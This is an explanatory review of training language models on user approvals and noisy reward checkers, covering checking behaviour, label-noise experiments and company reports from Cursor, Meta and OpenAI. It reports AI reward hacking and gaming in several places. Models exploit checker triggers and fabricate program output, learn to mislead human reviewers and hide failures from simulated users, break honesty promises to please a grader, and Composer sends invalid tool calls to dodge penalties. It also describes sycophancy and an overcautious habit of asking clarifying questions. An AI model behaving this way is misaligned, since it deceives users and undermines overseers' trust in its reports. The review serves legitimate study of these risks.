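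Real users can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that the chance of finding an error within $t$ minutes is $1 - e^{-t/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. For a user who knows the true error rate $q$, the best checking time is

$$t = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{L},$$

and checking doesn't pay at all when $q$ is below $q^\dagger$. In Lijo's example, $\kappa$ is 5 minutes and a missed error costs 590 minutes more than one found now, so $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%.

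Oddly, the user therefore approves the same number of errors however good the model is, until it is so good that the user stops checking. Each time the model improves, the user checks a little less, which offsets the improvement. In terms of discrimination, $f = q^\dagger/q$ and $J = 1 - q^\dagger/q$, which gives the following values.

| Model's error rate | Checking time per output | Errors approved per 1,000 outputs | $J$ |
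|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 8.5 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | none | 5 | 0 |

This user's approvals eventually carry no information, even though the user judges the model correctly and has a lot to lose from an error. The user is well served throughout. The exact pattern depends on Lijo's formula for finding errors, and with other formulas the number of approved errors gradually changes as the model improves.

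Users who trust the model too much approve more of its errors. If the true error rate is 20% but the user believes it is 2%, approved errors rise tenfold to 85 per 1,000, and $J$ falls from 0.96 to 0.58. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when it knew the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. It also switched between checking everything and checking nothing instead of adjusting gradually. The test used one AI model with explicit costs, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

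Users who stop checking also struggle to learn the AI's true error rate. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its answers, and otherwise get a noisier and more optimistic impression. Lijo calculates that someone would need to check 352 outputs in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. A developer who stops checking after thirty good changes has much weaker evidence.

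Paying people for accuracy becomes expensive for the same reason. Suppose a check costs the reviewer £1 in effort and catches 90% of errors. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for a correct result must exceed £5.56 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, £22 if it is wrong 5% of the time and £111 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem, including random spot checks and rules that reward agreement between reviewers. For some rules, their proof guarantees only a slower rise in cost. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier called this the "human-AI contracting paradox", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Most people who click "accept" in a product receive no payment for the label.

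### When users reject without checking

The formula $f = 1 - cd$ assumes that users approve whatever they don't check. Some may instead reject it. Let $u$ be the chance that a user approves an unchecked output and $h$ the chance that a check leads the user to reject a right one. Discrimination is then

$$J = c(d - h).$$

The value of $u$ drops out because unchecked verdicts don't depend on whether the output is right or wrong. A distrustful user who rejects everything without looking therefore distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones no better than a trusting user who approves everything.

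Distrustful users affect fine-tuning differently from trusting ones. Suppose users of the later version check 20% of outputs and reject the rest. They approve 190 right outputs and 1 wrong one, so only 0.5% of the training examples are wrong, compared with 4.1% for trusting users. But the company throws away 760 right outputs. Yazan and colleagues cite research suggesting that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when it is much more accurate than humans, and they consider such underreliance understudied.

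Unchecked verdicts become more harmful when they depend on appearance. Suppose users approve 95% of unchecked outputs in an attractive style and 85% in a plainer style, but the plainer style is right ten percentage points more often. When users check 80% of outputs, correctness adds 7.2 points to the plainer style's approval rate ($0.72 \times 10$) and appearance adds 2 points to the attractive style's ($0.2 \times 10$), so the plainer style is approved more often. When users check only 20%, correctness adds 1.8 points and appearance adds 8, so the attractive style is approved more often. The order flips when checking falls below about 53%. The decline in checking causes this reversal by itself, even though users who check are equally good at finding errors in both styles.

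Mistaken rejections also matter more as errors become rare. If users reject 5% of the right outputs they check, users of the early version reject 32 right outputs and 144 wrong ones, so 82% of their rejections are correct. Users of the later version reject 9 or 10 right outputs and 9 wrong ones, so only about half of their rejections are correct. Including these mistaken rejections lowers the later version's $J$ only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17.

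Reviewers who are less accurate than the model can still provide useful labels. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were less accurate than the AI that was right 85% of the time. Suppose that, per 100 applications, they had caught 9 of its 15 errors but overruled 20 of its 85 right recommendations. Their decisions would have been 74% accurate, close to their actual accuracy, and $J$, the share of wrong outputs they rejected minus the share of right outputs they rejected, would have been 0.36. The company should not have let them make the final decision, but it could still have learned from their disagreements with the AI. If checkers reject right outputs more often than wrong ones, however, $J$ is negative and more checking does more harm.

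### When users check the right outputs, or lose the skill to check

The example also assumes that users check right and wrong outputs equally often, but users may be able to tell where errors are likely. Suppose the later version's users still make 200 checks, but these cover 30 of the 50 wrong outputs instead of 10. They would catch 27 errors, and $J$ would be 0.54 instead of 0.18. If the 200 checks covered all 50 wrong outputs, $J$ would be 0.9, higher than for the early version.

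The evidence that users can direct their checks where they are needed is mixed. The spacecraft students mostly gave up the readings they didn't need, but the people Yazan and colleagues studied did not target their searches at the chatbot's wrong answers. If users direct their checks at outputs that look unfinished and the remaining errors are in polished ones, $J$ will be even lower than the formula gives.

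The chance of catching an error may also fall below 90%. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who build skill by dealing with an AI's failures and lose it while they leave the work to the AI. As the AI fails less often, people have fewer chances to learn, so they must do a larger share of the work themselves to keep their skills. For example, if skill fades at a twentieth of the rate at which failures build it, that share is 20% when the AI fails on one case in five and 50% when it fails on one in twenty. The result depends on how much people also learn from checking correct outputs, which the paper considers as a variation.

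Training can lower the share of errors that users catch, even if users stay equally skilled and careful. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors, of which users catch 80%, and 100 hidden ones, of which they catch 10%. If the next round of training removes errors in proportion to how often users caught them, 20 obvious errors and 90 hidden ones remain. The same users would now catch 23% of the errors, down from 45%. In real training, fixing one error can also fix similar ones that nobody noticed. But to the extent that a model learns only from the errors users catch, it will keep making the ones they miss.

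## Training experiments that compare random and patterned feedback errors

Most experiments on training with faulty labels use mathematics or code, where a program checks each output. Because researchers know which outputs are right, they can add labelling errors of a chosen kind and measure what the model learns from them. They usually train the model with the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier, using the program's verdicts instead of users' verdicts.

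The algorithm's response to a label should carry over to user feedback because the algorithm receives only a 1 or a 0. A false approval has the same effect whether it comes from a weak test or from a developer who didn't open the payment code. The pattern of errors carries over less easily. An automatic checker usually makes the same mistake each time it scores the same output, while users differ from each other and change over time. Checkers also score several answers to the same question, whereas a user usually sees one. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the kind of harm a pattern of errors does than to how much harm it would do in a product.

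### Random errors

Rad and colleagues predicted that when discrimination, $J$, is positive, random errors only slow learning. To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems. The table shows the share it solved afterwards, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | Wrong programs approved | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
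|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The gain shrank as $J$ fell and almost vanished at zero. A $J$ of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the results do not show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

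In the two conditions with a $J$ of 0.3, the model gained 1.8 points when all the errors were false approvals, as with users who accept whatever they don't check, and 3.2 points when they were all false rejections. This difference may partly reflect how weak the model was at the start. The algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is small when a model is usually wrong and the checker also rejects most of its right answers. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the formula for large groups gives the opposite result. The average gap in scaled reward between right and wrong answers would be about 2.5 with the false approvals and 0.7 with the false rejections.

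False approvals also did more harm in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026), where the errors came from a model that predicts how an agent's environment responds. The trained agent scored 45.0% with uncorrected rewards. Correcting false failures in a random half of the groups raised this to 52.5%, and correcting false successes raised it to 60.5%. But false successes were 2.9 to 10.9 times as common, so there were more of them to correct. Correcting both kinds gave only 55.0%, which suggests some of these differences are due to chance.

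Models vary a lot in how well they tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, which used a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Random errors can therefore do more than slow learning, depending on the model and the training set-up.

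### Labels made from the model's own mistakes

A checker can also give wrong labels because its answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key made entirely of the model's own wrong answers, and reported a test score within 5% of the score from training on clean data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, suspected that many of these "wrong" answers were right, and found that 8 in a random sample of 20 were. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the software had failed to match the same answer written in a different format.

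Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, using symbolic software and then a GPT-5 judge. They checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand and added the mistakes they found to its instructions. The final sample of 100 contained no mistakes. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. They then trained the same model on various mixtures of right and wrong answer keys.

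Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by an average of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. With only wrong keys, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each.

Zhu and Kang attribute the harm to confirmation bias. The wrong answers came from the model itself, so it already tended to give them, and its average reward was 149% higher than with the correct keys. Training therefore did little to push it toward other solutions, and its responses became shorter.

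They also tested a standard correction that adjusts the training updates for a known rate of labelling errors, and gave it the true rate, which a company would rarely know. With half the keys wrong, neither this correction nor four other modified algorithms improved on the ordinary one by more than 2 points on all the tests at once. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but these keys were always right on some questions and always wrong on others. A company that knew only its users' average false-approval rate would have a similar problem if the errors clustered in payment code.

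These losses may overstate the harm from false approvals, because an incorrect answer key also causes false rejections. It marks one particular wrong answer as correct and the right answer as wrong, so $J$ is negative on that question. A developer who accepts everything would also approve the right code, so the feedback would not push the model away from it.

Zhu and Kang also do not compare the model's own mistakes with the same number of randomly flipped rewards. They did train on answer keys made of random whole numbers, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, a worse result than its own mistakes gave. But a random number almost never matches an answer the model would write, so these keys reject nearly every answer rather than flipping some of the verdicts.

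*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison, although it involves no training. Bodner mislabelled some of the examples in each prompt to a classification model. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the categories, and by 7.0 points when they named an easily confused category.

Human mistakes in answer keys can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected ones. However, people wrote these queries, so the errors may differ from those the models would make.

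*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports much greater tolerance for wrong keys made from a model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, results stayed close to those from clean data in most settings. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but got worse at 50% on problems about graphs, as did Llama models. These results fit Zhu and Kang's at low rates, where the losses were small, but fit less well at high rates. Zhu and Kang found right answers among the supposedly wrong ones in the earlier dataset, and such mislabeling would make any model look more tolerant than it is.

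Work on training strong models with labels from weaker ones suggests why a model's own mistakes could be hard to correct. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a strong model can correct its teacher's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional errors. Random errors are hard to fit because they follow no rule, but a model can fit a label that repeats its own mistake without learning a new rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared three kinds of labelling error: errors the strong model could easily imitate, random noise, and a mixture of the two. It found that the structure of the errors mattered a great deal, as well as their number.

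### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Before training, two of the models answered correctly 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. The table shows their accuracy after training.

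| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Approving near misses did far more damage than approving half of all wrong answers at random. By about step 50 of 500, the models had learned to get close enough to the right number that the checker approved nearly all their answers. Right and wrong answers then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. Training had pushed $J$ from above zero towards zero.

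The two trigger words had different effects because each came with different behaviour. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic mostly as before, but those that learned to write "python" wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output. The reward no longer depended on correct arithmetic, and these models lost the ability to do it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, which is how far above or below its group's average a perfect checker would score an output containing the trigger, averaged over all such outputs. If the value is negative, outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than the others. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared before doing any harm. Triggers with a positive value tended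 to make learning stall below the level reached with clean training.

In the earlier example of two coding styles, style B was also a common trigger with a negative value, because the assistant used it half the time and it contained more errors than style A. That example assumed that each style's accuracy would stay the same, but the arithmetic experiments show that a model can also lose a skill once its rewards stop depending on that skill.

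The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed training. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker approve near misses only above the right number, or only below it, it made fewer mistakes than when it approved both, but training went worse, apparently because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate. A company that measured its users' false-approval rate only once, before training, could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

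False rejections were much less dangerous, even when they followed a pattern. When one checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

Some conditions made the errors harder to exploit. When the checker approved answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models no longer exploited the word. Beck's annotators approved 69% of the figures that broke the task's rules, a rate between these two. Rewarding outputs of a particular length mostly delayed learning, because the models had difficulty producing the right length consistently.

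Most of these runs started from models that had not been trained to follow instructions. A model with that training, which product assistants also have, never wrote "python", so that fault did not affect it. But it collapsed when the checker approved near misses, unless the checker accepted only those within 0.01% of the right number. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding it for getting close taught it nothing. This is the most worrying result for user feedback, because a capable assistant's remaining mistakes are often near misses, such as the retry loop in the payment code that works except when the bank is slow.

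### Whether unchecked approvals can be exploited

In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of labelling errors matters more than their rate. They find that random errors mostly slow learning, while false approvals that a model can learn to trigger may cause training to stall or collapse. Errors tied to particular questions, which the model cannot trigger at will, gradually erode accuracy or do limited harm.

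The survey's distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, but other studies also support it. When researchers used a language model as the checker, one trained model began 94% of its outputs with the phrase "Thought Process:", which the checker tended to approve. In another study with an AI judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In contrast, many wrong programs passed a set of weak programming tests without affecting accuracy on other problems, and these false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps.

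Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of the effects but not their size, because the studies' set-ups differ too much. They restricted the survey to automatically computed rewards, so it does not cover training on live user approvals.

Researchers disagree about which of these categories best describes unchecked approvals. Gupta and Joshi put Zhu and Kang's wrong keys among the errors that a model cannot exploit. Each key was fixed before training, and the model could earn its reward only by giving one particular wrong answer to one question. Learning that answer would not help it win false approvals on other questions. On this view, false approvals that follow the model's mistakes should reduce accuracy gradually as they become more numerous.

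Zhu and Kang, however, describe the model as exploiting its own flawed tendencies. The disagreement is partly about what counts as exploitation. Their model already gave many of the wrong answers that earned rewards, so it did not have to discover a trick. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates wrong labels by whether the model can produce the wrong answer itself. Training can reinforce only answers that the model writes, and it easily reinforces those the model writes often.

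User approvals also differ from a fixed key because they depend on what the current model produces. A developer who no longer opens the assistant's changes will approve new plausible mistakes as readily as old ones, so the assistant can be rewarded for any wrong answer that looks right. Such approvals seem closer to the checker that approved near misses, which would make them more dangerous than Gupta and Joshi's category implies.

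When a model is trained on labels it supplies itself, the labels change along with the model, and performance can collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), researchers used the model's most common answer to each question as the correct label. Performance improved, then fell rapidly as the labels became less accurate. When the researchers removed the wrong labels from training, performance stayed stable, so these errors were the main cause of the collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. User feedback differs from these experiments because even inattentive users notice some errors, while a model that grades itself receives no outside information.

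There are also reasons to expect gradual harm. If users overlook every kind of error equally often, the model has no pattern to exploit, and training should still improve it, though slowly. Users who catch half of the errors of a particular kind may prevent the model from learning to make them, as in the runs where the checker approved "python" half the time.

An experiment could settle this by training copies of the same model on the same tasks with three sets of labels:

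- False approvals scattered at random over the wrong outputs.
- The false approvals that reviewers gave to the first version's outputs, kept unchanged throughout training.
- New approvals that the same reviewers give to each successive version.

The researchers would match the number of false approvals in the first round and check every version against independently established answers. Comparing the random labels with the unchanged ones would show how much harm the pattern causes, and comparing the unchanged labels with new ones would show whether the model learns to exploit the reviewers. If it does, a growing share of outputs should contain the kinds of error that reviewers overlook, and approval should keep rising while accuracy stalls or falls. If it doesn't, the false-approval rate for each kind of error should stay roughly constant.

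### Training on approval from people and simulated users

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether models learn to win approval without doing better work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They scored the answers with reward models based on human judgments. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests. People with experience in each task then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

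After training, reviewers approved more outputs, including a larger share of the wrong ones, although the models had barely become more accurate. Reviewers took at least as long as before and wrote slightly more of their own tests for the programs, so less checking does not explain the change. In terms of the formula $f = 1 - cd$, the chance $c$ that they checked an output held steady while the chance $d$ of catching an error fell. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being right, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled reviewers much less often. This comparison is good evidence that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

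The experiment used the reviewers' judgments to measure the result but not to train the models, so it did not test a full cycle of declining checks and retraining. It does show that the false-approval rate can rise during training even if people remain careful, and a drop in checking would raise it further.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and it reliably learned harmful ways of winning approval. In one setting, the users could not see whether the chatbot had completed a task, and it learned to hide its failures. This setting is the closest of theirs to approval given without checking, because users who could see the outcome would have rated the chatbot differently.

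In some of the other settings, users reward harmful advice because they like it, which more careful checking would not necessarily prevent. In one of these, only a small minority of users could be influenced this way, and the chatbot learned to treat them differently from everyone else. Average feedback quality can therefore look good while a model exploits a few users. Language models simulated the users, and Williams and colleagues consider the simulated behaviour plausible for certain minorities but not representative of users in general.

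Both experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In more recent work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether larger models take account of how they are graded. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

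The researchers then gave the models tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also sided more with the grader's supposed preferences in coding style, although the trend varied between tests.

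This could make rare weaknesses in feedback easier to exploit. In the arithmetic experiments, a model could discover a trigger only if it already produced it sometimes. A model that acts on beliefs about its grader could aim for whatever it thinks the grader will approve. However, Højmark and colleagues gave the models these beliefs directly, and the grader was automated. Their results do not show that a model would infer from ordinary approvals which errors its users overlook.

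Learning to exploit one weakness may also make a model more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after other researchers had trained it to cheat on tests. Reversing the model's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour by 33 percentage points before that training and by 86 points after it. If approving code that passes a developer's tests but doesn't work properly has the same effect, the harm could extend beyond the kinds of error the developer overlooked.

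## What companies report from training on user feedback

A few companies, including Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, have described how they train models on their customers' reactions. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026), and the product became Grok Build that November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Training on accepted suggestions

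Cursor Tab predicts what a developer will do next and suggests it, and the developer can press Tab to accept. The model runs whenever the developer types or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains the model on developers' responses to its suggestions.

Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion could then earn a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

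$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, partly because it takes account of the suggestion's size.

Cursor uses these rewards for direct reinforcement learning. The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect users' responses to it before the next update. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

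The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would have risen by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). The new model seems mainly to have dropped suggestions that developers would have rejected, which is a benefit because unwanted suggestions are distracting.

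But the reward does not depend on whether accepted code is right. A wrong suggestion that developers accept 60% of the time earns 0.35 on average, while a right one that they accept 40% of the time earns 0.15. *Reading Between the Lines* also found that this immediate signal may arrive before the developer has thought about the code. Cursor does not report how many accepted suggestions were wrong, or whether that number changed as users gained experience.

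### A new version every five hours

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so Cursor also trains Composer on real users' responses. Each cycle has four steps:

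1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its own tests and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the training data close to what the current model produces. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

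Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 at the same time. The improved version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, its users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and its responses were 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no baseline rates or margins of error.

Because the test ran both versions at once, users' growing experience is unlikely to explain the gains. But the same kinds of user reaction served as both the training signal and the measure of success. Suppose users notice half of all errors and complain about each one. Complaints would fall by 3.13% if the model made 3.13% fewer errors, or if the errors became slightly harder to see and users noticed 48.4% of them instead of 50%. The figure for edits that stay in the codebase is ambiguous in the same way. Faster responses could also explain some of the drop in complaints.

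Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format instructions the agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

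In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward gave Composer no incentive ever to stop asking them. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

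### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues accept that training on live feedback gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that the exploits are less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, earning more of it makes the model better by definition.

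This argument is persuasive for failures that interrupt the user's work. A developer who asks for a change and receives a broken command or yet another question will notice. Users also run code in far more settings than any benchmark covers, so an error that one developer's tests miss may show up in another's.

Cursor's two examples don't provide much support for the argument, though. In both, Composer exploited the rules that turned users' behaviour into rewards, and did not need to fool the users. Cursor also says that monitoring revealed the excessive questions. Both exploits were visible in the data, as invalid calls or missing edits. If Composer instead learned to make errors that users overlook, Cursor's measures would show an improvement.

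Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An hour is long enough for a developer to discover that code crashes, but perhaps not that it charges customers twice. If the first double charge happens a week later, Cursor could have released more than 30 new versions by then. A measure of how long edits survive could eventually detect the error, but Cursor doesn't say how long an edit must last to count as surviving.

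Benchmarks can test for this kind of error more strictly than users do. A simulated environment can include a slow bank and test every attempt against it, which few developers would do by hand. The tests that Cursor runs before each release could catch such errors if someone had thought to cover them. Users and benchmarks therefore miss different errors, and feedback from users mostly corrects the errors they can see.

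The argument depends on the reward measuring what users want, which it doesn't do when users approve outputs without checking them. The developer wants code that charges each customer once, but the reward records only that the developer kept the code.

Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks and return to the user less often. It thinks this will make feedback rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. A developer can test a finished feature more thoroughly than a fragment of one, but a large change takes longer to read, which gives people more reason not to read it. Cursor has not reported which effect is larger, or how accurate the feedback Composer gets from new or experienced users is.

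Records of Cursor users' work have also been used to train a larger model, Grok 4.5. Cursor says it trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI and that the data included trillions of tokens on how users interact with code and software tools. It doesn't say whether users' acceptances served as labels.

### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-up ratings

Meta has been more cautious about user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted the characters to be engaging, and seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests.

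The main reward came from a preference model, which learned from trained annotators' choices between pairs of responses. Meta also built models to predict user behaviours, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions of these two behaviours agreed closely with the preference model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still judged such models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because they found four biases that a chat model could exploit.

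One bias came from when users chose to react. They often gave no rating to an early clarifying question and then a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions, the opposite of the fault in Composer's reward. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, which led the predictor to favour flattery.

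The other two biases came from the surrounding conversation. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could do well by detecting the activity without evaluating the response. The predictor also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Each of these biases could arise even if every user read the response closely and rated it sincerely. In a product where correctness matters, they would add to any false approvals caused by a lack of checking.

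In an earlier Meta project, Han and colleagues also found that users tended to rate goodbyes highly. People often used heart emojis to close a conversation, and a model trained too strongly to earn hearts repeated phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline but scored lower on Meta's measures of helpfulness and safety. Meta had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten model versions, the changes in the rate of hearts that the reward model predicted also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. Neither correlation measures whether the responses that received hearts were correct.

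For the AI characters, Meta used predictions of user behaviour in a more limited way. Its software generated several responses to each message, ranked them, and kept the best one if it scored above a threshold. The ranking included the predicted chances that the user would give a thumbs-up and that they would continue. Meta then fine-tuned the chat model on the selected responses. It still used reinforcement learning, but relied mainly on the preference model to guide it.

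This caution came partly from the failure of version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Meta concluded that it had optimised too hard against one reward model, and then tried to keep such win rates below 65%.

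Meta could discover this failure within a week because it could measure engagement directly. But engagement might not fall if a model gave wrong answers that users believed. The characters' history suggests that a model can become more appealing while becoming less accurate. Human evaluators slightly preferred each version to the one before, yet version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. Meta finished version 7 before the public launch, so public ratings are unlikely to explain the drop.

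Nie and colleagues tested the quality of their annotators' labels by asking three people to judge each pair of responses. A preference model's agreement with one annotator's choices was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where all three annotators had agreed, the model's agreement with them rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Models trained on the choices of single annotators did about as well on these pairs. These results would be expected if the disagreements were mostly random, since random errors can hide an improvement in a test without preventing a model from learning. Unanimous annotators can still miss the same errors, and Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter standards.

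Thumbs-up ratings and continued conversations are fairly immediate signals. Meta compared them with annotators' preferences but not with whether the responses were true. It also did not report whether the quality of these signals changed as people used the characters for longer.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving user ratings was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

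OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

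OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the ratings, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

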